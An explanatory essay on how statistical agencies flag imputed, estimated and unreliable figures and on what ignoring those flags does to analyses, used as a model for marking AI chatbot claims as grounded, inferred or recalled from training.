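# Marking Which AI Claims Are Grounded in Data and Which Are Inferred or Imputed

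## What it means for a figure or a claim to be observed, imputed or inferred

Some of the figures that statistical agencies publish come from survey answers, tax records or instruments. The agencies estimate others because somebody did not answer, a place was too small to survey well, or the period in question has not happened yet. Many agencies mark these estimates with a short code so that users can distinguish them from collected figures. A chatbot's reply may similarly combine a sentence from a web page, a number from a calculation and something the model learned in training, all written in the same style. Marking AI claims would mean telling the reader, as agencies do in their tables, how each claim came about or how far to rely on it.

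### When people skip the income question

Suppose a survey asks a thousand households about their income and 150 leave the question blank. Statisticians call this item nonresponse. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Item Allocation Rates Definitions* also applies the term to invalid answers. The agency running the survey then has to decide how to handle the 150 missing incomes.

When people don't answer a survey question, the agency can leave the gap. Little and Samuhel, in *Alternative Models for CPS Income Imputation*, recall that in the early 1960s the Census Bureau's published data left out people who refused to report their income. This does little harm if the households that don't report resemble those that do, and for much of the earnings distribution they seem to. But *Trouble in the Tails*, a study of earnings nonresponse in US household surveys, finds that the lowest and highest earners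 are the least likely to report, so the surveys show too few of both.

The agency can also copy an answer from another respondent. *A Review of Hot Deck Imputation for Survey Non‐response* (Andridge and Little, 2010) defines a hot deck as a method that replaces each missing value with an observed response from a "similar" unit. Suppose a full-time electrician in her forties doesn't report her wage. The agency finds a donor, another electrician of about the same age and hours who did report one, and fills in the donor's wage. The result depends heavily on what counts as similar, and Andridge and Little found no consensus on the best way to apply the method. The Census Bureau calls this kind of copying "allocation". It uses "assignment" for filling a gap by rule from the same person's other answers. For example, the school grade a person attends often determines the highest level they have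 completed.

The agency can also predict the answer from a model, such as a regression of income on age, education and occupation. Agencies use models for whole places too. For its *Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates*, the Census Bureau combines direct survey estimates with administrative records, population estimates and census data to produce a median household income for every US county. The Census Bureau (2026) describes the programme as the only source of single-year income and poverty statistics for all 3,143 counties and 13,126 school districts, and the federal government uses it to allocate school funding.

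These cases give most of the vocabulary:

- An observed value is one that the agency collected from a respondent, a record or an instrument.
- An edited value began as an observed one, but the agency changed it, usually because it was impossible or clashed with another answer (a nine-year-old with a doctorate).
- An imputed value fills a gap where the observation is missing. A rule, a donor or a model may supply it.
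- A modelled estimate is a figure that a statistical model produces, often for places or years with little or no data.
- A forecast concerns a time still to come. An estimate, by contrast, concerns a quantity that already exists.

The distinction between an estimate and a forecast comes from SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), part of an international standard for exchanging statistics. SDMX defines an observation's status as information on the quality of a value, or on an unusual or missing value. A mark, or flag, is the code, symbol or label that gives this information for one figure or claim. It is much shorter than the figure's provenance, the full record of where the figure came from and what people or programs did to it.

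Reducing that record to one code loses information. For example, total income in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's largest household survey, is the sum of eight components. The bureau's *Item Allocation Rate for Total Income* explains that the total counts as allocated if any component is, however small. A household that reported its whole salary but skipped a question about a little interest is therefore classed with one that reported nothing. In 2022 this method helped push the response rate for an income measure below the bureau's 70 percent standard, although each component easily met the standard on its own. Anyone marking figures this way must first decide what unit each mark covers, such as the total or a single component.

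### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text piece by piece, computing at each step which continuations are probable given the text so far. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu et al., 2025) expresses this process as a conditional probability, P(y | x, E, M, T, θ). Here y is the output and x is what the user typed. E is external context, such as retrieved documents or tool results, and is empty if the system used neither. M is the model, T is its training data, and θ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted.

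The content of an AI system's answer can come from sources it retrieves, calculations it runs, or patterns it learned in training. If a user asks how median income in a county has changed since 2019, and why, the system may search the web and find the two medians on a government page. It may then run a short program to calculate the percentage change. Finally, it may attribute the rise to a new factory in the area, an explanation that comes from its training and that no page it opened mentions.

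Users can't assume they know whether a model searched the web for a given answer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Giving one OpenAI model the search instructions written for another changed the number of searches, but the differences between the models themselves had a larger effect.

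The unit to mark is the claim, the smallest statement in a text that can be checked on its own. A whole answer is too large, for the same reason that total income is. "Median income rose 12 percent to $71,000" contains two claims. A grounded claim is supported by an identified source, record or calculation. An inferred claim goes beyond what its sources state by a step of reasoning. If one page gives the rise in incomes and another the rise in prices, the statement that households became better off is an inference from both. A recalled claim is one the model produces from its training, with no source text to work from. The statement about the factory is a recalled claim, though it may well be true.

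Real answers mix these kinds of claims. Amani and colleagues split responses that had used web search into claims and had judge models compare each claim with the text of the pages. The citation placed right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims were supported by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. About 15 to 20 percent were supported by neither the cited nor the uncited pages. The researchers say these "potentially" come from the models' internal knowledge. They are right to be cautious, because a claim can also fail this check if it is an inference or if the system misread a page.

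### Origin and reliability

The origin of a value or claim is how it came about, and its reliability is how likely it is to be right. People easily confuse the two, and the official codes don't separate them. SDMX puts "forecast value" and "low reliability" in a single list, and describes the codes in that list as "heterogeneous" and grouped for practical and historical reasons.

An observed value can be less accurate than an imputed one. Meyer, Mittag and Goerge (2022), in *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation and Their Effects on Estimates*, linked three US household surveys to food stamp records from Illinois and Maryland to check whether the surveys correctly recorded which households received the benefit. Households that had collected food stamps commonly told the survey they had not. In the 2001 forerunner of the American Community Survey, 33 percent of all true recipient households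 appeared as nonrecipients. Among recipient households whose answers the Census Bureau had imputed, only 3 percent did.

The same imputation procedure wrongly recorded 28 percent of true nonrecipients as recipients, against 0.7 percent in the full sample, so we can't conclude that imputation works better. It recorded 65 percent of the households with missing answers as recipients, when 53 percent were. Overestimating how many households are recipients reduces the number of recipients missed but increases the number of nonrecipients wrongly counted. The pattern is different in the other two surveys, the Current Population Survey and the Survey of Income and Program Participation.

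| Survey | Recipients missed, all households | Recipients missed, imputed answers | Nonrecipients wrongly counted, all households | Nonrecipients wrongly counted, imputed answers | Households with imputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey (forerunner) | 33.1% | 3.2% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 471 |
| Current Population Survey | 49.0% | 79.6% | 0.8% | 9.7% | 393 |
| Survey of Income and Program Participation | 22.8% | 28.8% | 1.6% | 7.2% | 842 |

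The imputed samples are small. Because "all households" includes them, the contrast with answers that households gave themselves is somewhat larger than the table suggests. Still, answers marked "imputed" had a miss rate of 3 percent in one survey and 80 percent in another. The mark does carry some information, since roughly 15 percent of imputed answers in the first survey were wrong, counting both kinds of error, against about 3 percent of all answers. But working out those error rates required the food stamp records as well as the mark.

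Income itself has the same problem. *Do Older Americans Have More Income Than We Think?* (2017), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the 2012 median income of households headed by someone aged 65 or over was $33,800 in the Current Population Survey and $44,400 in administrative records linked to the same sample. Imputed answers may account for part of that gap, since the survey figure includes them. However, the Census Bureau states in a 2020 glossary that some values, including educational attainment, are more accurate when they come from a similar person or household. The glossary doesn't specify the alternative, which is presumably filling the gap by rule.

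Whether an AI claim is grounded is likewise separate from whether it is true. A New York Times article, which the Miami Herald ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes a claim that was grounded but false. Thomas Germain, a podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and named himself the winner. A day later, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above the search results, listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his win, which the blog post supported.

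Correct answers without full support are much more common. Oumi, a company that builds claim-checking models, ran more than 4,000 factual questions through Google and judged correctness and support separately. In early 2026, about 91 percent of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. According to the Miami Herald article, accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent between October 2025 and February 2026, while the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Google objected that the test questions contain errors and do not reflect real searches. The 56 percent also calls for caution because Oumi judged correctness only on the answer to the question but support on every claim in the overview, so a single unsupported detail could make a correct answer count as unsupported.

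Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found almost no sign that better-grounded answers are more accurate. They put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that cited pages supported about 57 percent of the cited statements they could check. Overviews with better support scored no higher against rubrics written by physicians (a rank correlation of 0.01), and overviews that cited nothing did about as well as the rest. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) likewise reports no significant link between how often a chatbot cites sources and how often it is right, though with six chatbots it could have detected only a very strong link.

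Amani and colleagues got a different result when they looked at single claims. ChatGPT claims supported by the citation beside them averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factuality, and claims with no support in any retrieved page averaged 2.84. The two findings are compatible because 89 percent of the accuracy points that overviews lost in the health audit were for omitted content, which has little to do with whether the sentences present are supported. The audit's null result is therefore weak evidence about whether a supported sentence is more likely to be true than an unsupported one. The claim-level comparison is a more direct test, and it suggests that a claim's origin is a real but modest guide to its reliability.

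### Two questions for any marking scheme

Marking origin correctly is harder for an AI system's claims than for data an agency has imputed itself. The agency's program can write the flag in the same step that fills the gap. An AI system can log the pages it retrieved and the programs it ran, but the log does not show which of them, if any, a particular sentence came from. Pang and colleagues distinguish methods that plant identifiable markers in a model or its data beforehand from methods that work backwards from the finished text, and the second kind gives only probabilistic conclusions. Even a visible citation may mislead about origin. Agnoli and colleagues raise the possibility that Google's system writes the answer first and then looks for pages that agree with it, which their data could neither confirm nor rule out. A mark of origin on an AI claim will therefore often be an inference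 itself, with its own error rate. A mark of reliability needs a different test, which is whether the claims marked as doubtful turn out wrong more often than the others.

The other question is whether the marks change what users do. Reliance is what a reader does with a figure or an answer, such as publishing it, putting it in a regression or taking the recommended dose. Trust is what the reader reports feeling about it. An analyst can report great distrust of imputed data and still use them in every model. Less reliance is not always better. A useful mark leads people to rely less on the values that are wrong while still using the ones that are right. An analyst who discarded every imputed answer in the first of the food stamp surveys would have removed many false recipients, but also the answers that best identified true recipients.

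## How statistical agencies mark their figures

### One missing wage and its flag

Suppose the electrician who did not report her wage was answering the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Imputation of Unreported Data Items* explains what happens to her record. A program first sorts the file by state, and by sampling area within each state, so that it doesn't fill a gap in a Maryland record with an answer from California. It then works through the questions in a fixed order, starting with age, race, sex and the other demographic items because it uses them to fill later gaps.

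When an answer is missing, the program first tries to work it out from other information in the person's record or household. For example, it can sometimes work out a missing occupation from the person's industry. For most labour force questions, it can also carry over the person's answer from the month before. If neither method works, it uses the hot deck.

The hot deck for a question is a set of cells, one for each combination of certain characteristics, and each cell holds a single answer. The weekly earnings deck uses age, race, sex, usual hours, occupation and education, which gives several thousand cells. Most other labour force questions have much smaller decks, with perhaps fewer than 100 cells. At the start of a month, each cell holds its last value from the previous month. Each record processed then either donates a value to its cell or receives one from it.

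Suppose a woman in the same cell as our electrician reported $1,240 a week. The program stores $1,240 in the cell, replacing the previous value. If the electrician's record comes next, the program fills in her blank wage with $1,240. Her donor is the last person before her in the cell who reported a wage, so a different sort order could have given her a different wage.

The survey's annual income supplement, the source of official US poverty statistics, uses a more elaborate search, which Hokayem, Raghunathan and Rothbaum describe in *Sequential Regression Multivariate Imputation in the Current Population Survey*. The program first looks for a donor who matches on 16 characteristics. These have more than 620 billion possible combinations, or cells, nearly all of them empty. If the program finds no donor, it drops some characteristics, uses broader categories for others and tries again. The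 third attempt uses 12 characteristics and 3.8 million cells, and the sixth and last uses 4 characteristics and 96 cells. Imputed incomes in the same file can therefore come from donors matched on as many as 16 characteristics or as few as 4.

Imputed amounts made up 34.7 percent of income in the 2011 supplement. Some of this came from the about 13 percent of people who answered the monthly survey but not the supplement. The bureau copies their entire supplement from a donor. The donor may have skipped questions too, so a copied income may itself be imputed.

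Beside each wage, the U.S. Census Bureau's data file has a second variable, the allocation flag, which shows whether the bureau supplied the value. In another of the bureau's surveys, the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), the flag also shows which method the bureau used. A flag of 2 means the hot deck, and 4 means a statistical model that rescales the hot-deck amount. Some people report only a range, such as $4,000 to $5,000 a month. If the model produces $4,600 for such a person, the bureau keeps that amount and sets the flag to 4. If the model produces $5,300, the bureau lowers the amount to $5,000, the top of the range, and sets the flag to 6. An analyst who distrusts one of these methods can drop the values it produced and keep the rest.

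A total can combine reported and imputed amounts, so flagging it requires a rule. In SIPP, a person's monthly earnings may be the sum of several jobs and several kinds of pay, each with its own flag. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 SIPP* note on these flags offers sample code that marks a total as imputed if any variable used to compute it was imputed. The American Community Survey applies the same strict rule to total income. The bureau wrote the code for "the most conservative data user possible". Because it also releases the flags for the components, a less cautious analyst could change the rule, for example to count a total as imputed only if more than a tenth of the money was.

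### One code per cell

Most people who use official statistics never open these files. They look at tables, in which one cell may combine thousands of answers. The observation-status list from SDMX, the data exchange standard, gives agencies a common set of codes for such cells. These are the main ones in version 2.3, which dates from November 2025:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Normal value |
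| E | Estimated by the agency that sends the figure |
| I | Imputed by the agency that receives the data |
| F | Forecast |
| P | Provisional; the agency almost certainly expects to revise it |
| B | Break in the series, for example because the method changed |
| U | Low reliability |
| V | As received from the respondent, with no further quality check |
| G | Experimental; definitions or methods still under development |
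| M | Missing because the value cannot exist |
| L | Missing because nobody collected it |
| Q | Missing because the agency suppressed it |
| X | From an outside organisation, status unavailable |

The codes E and I are easy to confuse. If a national statistical office has to report industrial output before all the factories have replied, it estimates the rest and sends the figure to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, marked E. If the national office sends nothing and Eurostat estimates the country's figure itself, the figure is marked I. Both offices might use the same method, so the code shows who made the estimate, not how they made it. SDMX clarified this in 2019.

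E is also broad. An agency may use it for a figure reconstructed for past years, an early figure from partial returns, the output of a pilot project, or data that it considers poor. The last two uses overlap with G and U. A user who sees an E knows that the agency did some estimating, but not whether the result is nearly as good as a full count.

Where the status code is optional, SDMX lets users assume that a cell without one is A, a normal value. But the code may be missing either because the agency checked the figure and found nothing unusual or because nobody recorded a status. Version 2.3 offers two codes to separate these cases, X for outside data that came without a status and _U for a status that is unknown for any other reason. Both only help if someone enters them. *Aggregating flags*, a Eurostat poster by Mészáros, reports that in February 2019 Eurostat's database held about 5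 million flagged values for the EU as a whole and about 27 million with no flag.

More than one code can apply to the same value. For example, a country might change its method and estimate the first figure under the new one, which would require both B and E. The SDMX guidelines therefore allow several flags on one observation, but some systems have room for only one, so SDMX also ranks the codes. Eurostat's *Introduction to flagr*, the manual for a small program that assigns flags, reproduces the ranking. Breaks come first, then the missing-value codes. Forecasts, estimates and provisional values rank lower, and low reliability ranks below those. A value that is both estimated and unreliable would therefore be marked E rather than U, although U is arguably the more useful warning.

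The problem gets worse when an agency adds flagged figures together. In Mészáros's example, a total has six components with the flags P, BP, U, PE, D and U. (D means that the definition differs slightly, and two letters mean that two flags apply.) The total's flag depends on the rule:

- If the highest-ranked flag wins, the total gets B, because of a single component.
- If the most common flag wins, it gets P, which appears three times.
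- If each flag counts in proportion to the size of its component (1, 3, 5, 4, 1 and 6), it gets U, with 11 of the 20 units against 8 for P.

Each rule is defensible, but a user who sees only the letter can't tell which one produced it. The weighted rule seems the most sensible, but Eurostat's program applies it with a threshold. Under the manual's suggested setting, a total gets a flag only if the winning flag covers at least half its value. On the manual's made-up test data, none of the seven yearly totals got a flag at that threshold, and four did at a threshold of a tenth. With the suggested setting, a total that was 45 percent estimated would carry no flag, and a user following the SDMX default would read it as normal.

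On 27 January 2025, Eurostat split its flags into two lists, one for observation status and one for confidentiality, so a value can now have a code from each. It also brought its codes closer to the SDMX letters, changing the flag for its own estimates from "s" to "i". The changes made the codes case-sensitive, which is awkward. A small "p" means provisional, and a capital "P" means information covered by a non-statistical secrecy agreement. A small "n" means not significant, and a capital "N" means not for publication.

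The United Nations goes further by recording a figure's origin separately from its status. *Guidelines for the Global Data Structure Definition for Sustainable Development Goals Indicators* (United Nations, 2021) says that a figure can carry an attribute called NATURE in addition to its observation status. NATURE records how the figure was produced, for example whether it came from the country or was estimated by an international agency. The distinction matters because the UN agency in charge of an indicator often intervenes when a country's own data have problems. *Is the SDG monitoring framework broken* (Development Initiatives, 2023) lists the results as "country-adjusted, modelled, estimated or global" data.

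A further field shows whether a figure was reported nationally or globally. It depends only on who sends the figure, so a number that a country collected itself is marked "global" when a UN agency passes it on. Only the NATURE field shows that the number came from the country. Observation status is mandatory but NATURE is optional, so an agency can follow the rules and still leave users unable to tell a country's own count from an international model's estimate.

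### When an estimate is too unreliable to publish

The standard error measures how far a survey estimate might be off because the agency asked only some of the population, which none of the origin codes show. In the simplest method, the margin of error for a 95 percent interval is 1.96 times the standard error. When an agency prints the margin beside each figure, readers can judge the figure's precision themselves. Many tables have no space for the margin, so agencies also summarize it with a letter or withhold the figure.

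Statistics Canada's *Quality indicators*, an archived table, grades estimates from A to F by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. An estimate gets an A ("excellent") below 5 percent, a B below 10, a C below 15 and a D ("acceptable") below 25. It gets an E ("use with caution") from 25 to 35 percent and an F ("too unreliable to be published") above 35 percent.

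The US National Center for Health Statistics has a stricter procedure for percentages. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the steps:

1. Suppress the percentage if it comes from fewer than 30 people, or from an effective sample of fewer than 30 (explained below).
2. Calculate a 95 percent interval by the Clopper-Pearson method, which keeps both ends between 0 and 100 percent. Suppress the percentage if the interval is 30 points wide or more. If it is 5 points wide or less, the percentage passes.
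3. For widths in between, divide the width by the percentage itself. Suppress the percentage if the result is more than 130 percent.
4. Send the percentage to an official for review if nobody in the sample had the condition, or if the survey covered too few separate areas to measure its own error well (fewer than 8 "degrees of freedom").

Suppose a survey interviews 120 adults in a rural region and finds that 10 percent have asthma. If the 120 are a simple random sample, the confidence interval runs from about 5.3 to 16.8 percent. But large surveys usually interview people in clusters to reduce travel, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview adds less information. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Reliability of Estimates* adjusts for this by dividing the sample size by the "design effect", the factor by which the survey's design inflates the variance.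 With a design effect of 2, the 120 interviews count as only 60.

| | Simple random sample of 120 | Clustered sample of 120, worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10% | 10% |
| Margin of error, simplest method | 5.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Clopper-Pearson interval | 5.3% to 16.8% | 3.8% to 20.5% |
| Width divided by estimate | 115% | 167% |
| US decision | Publish | Suppress |
| Coefficient of variation | 27% | 39% |
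| Canadian letter | E, use with caution | F, too unreliable |

(The US method makes a further small adjustment for degrees of freedom, which the table leaves out. It would widen the clustered interval a little more.)

The two agencies happen to agree here, but both rules give odd results if we reverse the question. In the clustered sample, 90 percent of adults do not have asthma. The interval is just as wide in percentage points, but dividing it by 90 instead of 10 gives 19 percent, so the US rule allows the agency to publish this figure. The coefficient of variation falls to 4 percent, which Canada would grade A. Readers can then subtract the published figure from 100 to get the 10 percent that was withheld. Parker and colleagues require a footnote in this case, warning that the complementary figure may be unreliable.

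The National Center for Health Statistics says that measures of relative error can be too strict with small percentages and too lenient with large ones. Its standard for percentages therefore no longer uses the relative standard error (also called the coefficient of variation) and includes a test of the confidence interval's width in percentage points. The center still uses the relative standard error for means, and identifies a mean as unreliable if that error is 30 percent or more.

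In large reports that cover many topics, where nobody has time to examine each number, Parker and colleagues let the agency automatically suppress every doubtful percentage. Where analysts evaluate estimates one at a time, they can argue for keeping a figure that fails the standard, with a note saying so. Suppression is the safest mark in that nobody can misuse a missing number, but it also discards the information in the estimate. Even the poor asthma estimate, for example, makes a rate of 40 percent very unlikely.

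The cut-offs are conventions. In its release guidelines for a different survey, Statistics Canada requires no warning for estimates with a coefficient of variation up to 16.5 percent. Estimates above that, up to 33.3 percent, are "marginal" and should carry an M. An estimate at 20 percent would therefore need a warning under these guidelines but be "acceptable" under the other scheme.

A third scheme, Statistics Canada's *Quality indicator interpretation*, bases each letter grade on both sampling error and the imputation rate. An estimate with a coefficient of variation of 4 percent gets an A if the agency imputed less than a tenth of it, a C if it imputed 40 percent, and an F if it imputed 60 percent or more. Including the imputation rate makes sense because a standard error calculated as if imputed answers were real is too small. But a reader who sees a C can't tell whether the sample was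 small or many of the answers were imputed, which separate marks would have shown.

The same letter can also mean different things at different agencies. In the standard symbols of Statistics Canada (2017), E means "use with caution" and F means "too unreliable to be published". In the SDMX list, E is an estimate and F is a forecast. The meaning of an unmarked figure is more consistent. Statistics Canada's *Symbols*, an older list, explains that a figure with no quality symbol is "acceptable or better", much as a cell with no code counts as normal in SDMX.

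### A label for the whole publication

Sometimes the doubt is about a method rather than a particular figure. If an office is trying out tax records in place of a survey, every number in the release depends on how well the tax records work. In the UK, such a release can be labelled "official statistics in development", a label that replaced "experimental statistics" in September 2023.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks whether official statistics comply with a code of practice, sets the policy for the label "official statistics in development". Its *Official Statistics in Development* limits the label to cases where the producer thinks users need to know about the development to interpret the figures. The label is temporary. After the evaluation, the producer can drop it, stop publishing the statistics, or carry on developing them. The regulator's *Guidance on producing official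 statistics in development* (2023) also requires the producer to open the release with a description of the methods and quality, and to publish a plan for the development.

The stated reason for the new name was clarity. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *How to make the National Statistics designation useful* had already proposed it as part of a wider effort to simplify how producers describe official statistics. Users had complained that information about quality was hard to find and that the level of quality was even harder to judge. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Clarifying National Statistics* reports that the regulator then tested seven possible labels. It interviewed six users and eight outside stakeholders, ran discussion groups with 21 government analysts, and held a workshop with its own staff. Participants supported a change, tended to prefer "development" to "testing",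 and wanted the word "official" included. There was also a strong view that the label should not be used to flag poor quality.

This small test measured which wording people found clearest, but not whether the label would change how they used the figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Designation refresh* reports that the regulator received five responses when it invited comments on its conclusions.

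It is also hard to keep quality out of the label. The Office for National Statistics, the UK's main producer of official statistics, advises users that statistics in development will potentially have "a wider degree of uncertainty". The nearest SDMX code, G, covers data that lack the quality users would normally expect from the provider. Strictly, the UK label describes how far a method has been developed, but readers will probably also take it as a comment on reliability, and they may be right to do so.

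Participants in the same interviews were reassured by a statement that the regulator had independently reviewed the statistics. They were sceptical of the producer's statement that it had reviewed its own work, and asked for links to the evidence.

### Why agencies are able to do this

Agencies can mark a figure's origin because they carry out the process that produces it. The program that fills the gap in the electrician's record also sets the flag. The office that estimated output for the missing factories has a list of the factories that replied. A health agency can calculate a design effect because it chose how many people to interview and where. The producer of a new series knows that the method changed because it made the change itself.

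This knowledge covers only the agency's own work. When a figure comes from an organisation that uses no flags, the receiving agency can only enter an X. It can estimate a value for a country that sent nothing, and mark it I, but it can't discover an imputation that the country made and didn't report. It also can't discover respondents' own errors this way. When the households that collected food stamps told the survey they hadn't, the agency received ordinary, valid answers. It didn't change them, so they have no allocation flag.

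## What goes wrong when imputation marks are ignored

The Current Population Survey file has a wage for every worker, including those who refused to give one. An analyst can calculate averages and run regressions without looking at the allocation flags, which mark the imputed wages. Ignoring the flags may do little harm to an overall average, as long as the donors resemble the people whose answers they supply, but it is more likely to distort comparisons between groups, trends over time and margins of error.

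### How copied wages shrink the union wage gap

Economists use this survey to estimate how much more union members earn than similar nonunion workers. Suppose the electrician who didn't report her wage belongs to a union. The hot deck doesn't match donors on union membership, and in 2001 only about 9 percent of private-sector workers belonged to unions, so she probably gets a nonunion worker's wage. The file still correctly lists her as a union member, so in a regression her record counts as evidence that membership makes no difference to pay.

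Hirsch and Schumacher (2004), in *Match bias in wage gap estimates due to earnings imputation*, derive the size of this error, which they call match bias. Let w be the average log wage of nonunion workers and w + G the average for union members, so that G is the true gap. (A gap of 0.20 in logs means that union members earn about 22 percent more.) Let rᵤ and rₙ be the shares of union and nonunion workers whose wages the bureau imputed. Let qᵤ and qₙ be the shares of those imputed wages that came from union donors. If the imputation is otherwise accurate, the averages in the file are:

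- Union members: w + G × [1 − rᵤ(1 − qᵤ)]
- Nonunion workers: w + G × rₙqₙ

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = G × [1 − rᵤ(1 − qᵤ) − rₙqₙ]

The two subtracted terms are the match error rates. The first is the share of union members who carry a nonunion wage, and the second is the share of nonunion workers who carry a union wage. If the hot deck always matched on union status, qᵤ would be 1, qₙ would be 0, and the bias would disappear.

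When the hot deck does not match on union status, union and nonunion workers get union donors at about the same rate, q. If both groups also skip the wage question at the same rate, r, the share given a donor of the wrong status is r(1 − q) for union workers and rq for nonunion workers. These shares add up to r, so a true wage gap of G is measured as G × (1 − r), whatever the value of q.

For example, suppose the true union wage gap is 0.20, the bureau imputed 30 percent of wages, and one donor in ten is a union member. Then 27 percent of union members are assigned a nonunion worker's wage, and 3 percent of nonunion workers are assigned a union member's wage. The measured gap is 0.20 × (1 − 0.27 − 0.03) = 0.14. An analyst who has the flags can drop the imputed wages, or count them to find the share of wages that were reported and divide 0.14 by that share, 0.70. Both methods give 0.20 if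 the people who skipped the question have the same union wage gap as everyone else.

*Reconsidering Union Wage Effects* (Hirsch 2003) estimates a private-sector union wage gap of 0.13 for 2001 with imputed wages included and 0.18 after correcting for match bias. The uncorrected estimate is 28 percent too low, at a time when about 30 percent of wages were imputed. Hirsch and Schumacher also put the bias for recent years at 5 percentage points. That is large relative to the union effect itself, which the median labour economist put at 15 percent in a survey Hirsch cites.

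Adding control variables such as industry makes the problem worse. The controls absorb some of the real differences between union and nonunion workers but none of the mismatches, so the mismatches make up a larger share of what is left.

Match bias also distorted the trend in the estimated union wage gap. The survey files left unreported earnings blank from 1973 to 1978 but included imputed values from 1979, and the estimated gap fell sharply. Hirsch attributes this fall, which had puzzled economists, largely to the imputed wages. Nonresponse then rose, which increased the bias and exaggerated the decline in the gap from the mid-1980s on.

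Dropping imputed wages depends on accurate flags, and for some years the survey's flags were inaccurate or missing. From 1989 to 1993 the allocation flag identified only about a fifth of the imputed earnings, so an analyst who dropped every flagged wage would have kept most of the imputed ones. The survey had no valid earnings flags for 1994 and most of 1995. For the 1989 to 1993 data, Hirsch and Schumacher identified imputed earnings by checking whether a second field, which held the answer before editing, was empty.

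The same bias affects any characteristic that the hot deck leaves out, such as industry or public-sector employment. It can also affect characteristics that the hot deck groups into broad categories, as *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey* (Bollinger and Hirsch, 2005) shows for schooling. If the hot deck puts everyone with a degree in one category, a person with a bachelor's degree may receive the wage of someone with a doctorate. Earnings then appear to rise too little with schooling within each category and jump too much between categories.

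Flags can't correct errors in the answers people gave. Some workers wrongly report being in a union. If 2 percent of all workers are misclassified, by Hirsch's formula an observed membership rate of 9 percent corresponds to a true rate of 7.3 percent, and about a fifth of the apparent members are nonunion workers. Correcting for this as well raises the estimated gap for 2001 from 0.18 to 0.24. But the 2 percent figure is an assumption based loosely on one small validation survey from 1977. The match bias correction is better supported because the flags show how many wages the bureau imputed.

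### A fall in migration that mostly didn't happen

In the late 2000s, Americans seemed to be moving between states much less than before. The published migration rate, the share of people who had lived in a different state a year earlier, fell from 3.1 percent in the 2000 survey to 1.4 percent in 2010, with a sudden drop in 2006. Newspapers blamed the recession, and the International Monetary Fund argued that slower migration was raising unemployment.

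Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl (2012), in *Interstate Migration Has Fallen Less Than You Think*, traced much of the reported fall in interstate migration to the order in which the Census Bureau processed its records. About a tenth of respondents didn't say where they had lived a year before. For these people, the hot deck copied whether the last matching donor had moved and where that donor had lived. The program then classified the move by comparing the copied address with the recipient's current one.

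From 2006 the bureau processed all the records in geographic order, so donors usually lived nearby. Before that, it sorted them geographically only within separate parts of the sample, and donors were often farther away. *A Sharp Drop in Interstate Migration?* (Kaplan 2011) gives the example of a person in Minneapolis whose donor lives in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and has just moved across town. The program copies the donor's old Sioux Falls address onto the Minneapolis record, which then shows a move from South Dakota to Minnesota that neither person reported.

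The flags let Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl split each year's sample into people whose migration answers came from the hot deck and everyone else. They counted an answer as imputed if it came, directly or indirectly, from a hot-deck donor, but not if the bureau had only inferred it from other members of the household. From 1999 to 2005, the interstate migration rate was three to five times as high among people with imputed answers as among the rest. Before and after those years, it was only slightly higher.

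They then calculated the rate without the imputed answers. As a check, they also made their own imputations for every year by a method that didn't change:

| Survey year | Published method, all answers | Without hot-deck answers | All answers, same imputation method every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.12% | 2.35% | 2.34% |
| 2005 | 2.59% | 1.93% | 1.94% |
| 2006 | 1.96% | 1.87% | 1.89% |
| 2010 | 1.44% | 1.38% | 1.39% |

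Between 2005 and 2006 the published rate fell by 0.63 points. Without the hot-deck answers it fell by 0.06, so the change in procedure explains about 90 percent of the drop. By the same calculation, the change explains 42 percent of the fall from 2000 to 2010. The rest was part of a real, steady decline since at least 1996, which the recession didn't speed up. Another Census Bureau survey supports the corrected figures. Its interstate rate fell by 0.40 points between 2005 and 2009, compared with 0.37 in the corrected series and 1.02 in the uncorrected one.

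The bureau hadn't documented the change for users. Its staff explained it when Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl asked about the discrepancy, and the bureau later put a note on its website. The SDMX code for a break in the series, B, would have warned people who look only at the published table. The allocation flags show which answers the bureau imputed each year, but not that the method changed.

The flags had other limits. For 1.6 percent of people, they marked the answer as coming from another household member who didn't exist, such as the spouse of an unmarried person. In the files for earlier years, the flags were absent or showed almost no imputed migration answers, which is one reason the corrected series starts in 1996. Nobody has explained why the imputed migration rate jumped in 1999 and 2000. The only change bureau staff could identify in 1999 was that they had rewritten the programs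 in a different computer language, which they said should have made no difference.

### Standard errors that are too small

Even a perfect imputation method causes problems when analysts treat its output as observed data. If a survey file lists an imputed $1,240 for an electrician who didn't report her earnings, statistical software treats that number as her answer. It then calculates the standard error as though the survey had 1,000 real answers instead of 850.

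Rubin (1983), in *Imputing Income in the CPS*, argues for filling each gap several times instead of once. The electrician might get $1,240 in one copy of the data, $1,090 in the next and $1,310 in a third. The analyst runs the same calculation on each of the m copies and averages the results. The spread between the copies then shows how much the missing answers matter. Rubin's formula for the total variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

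T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

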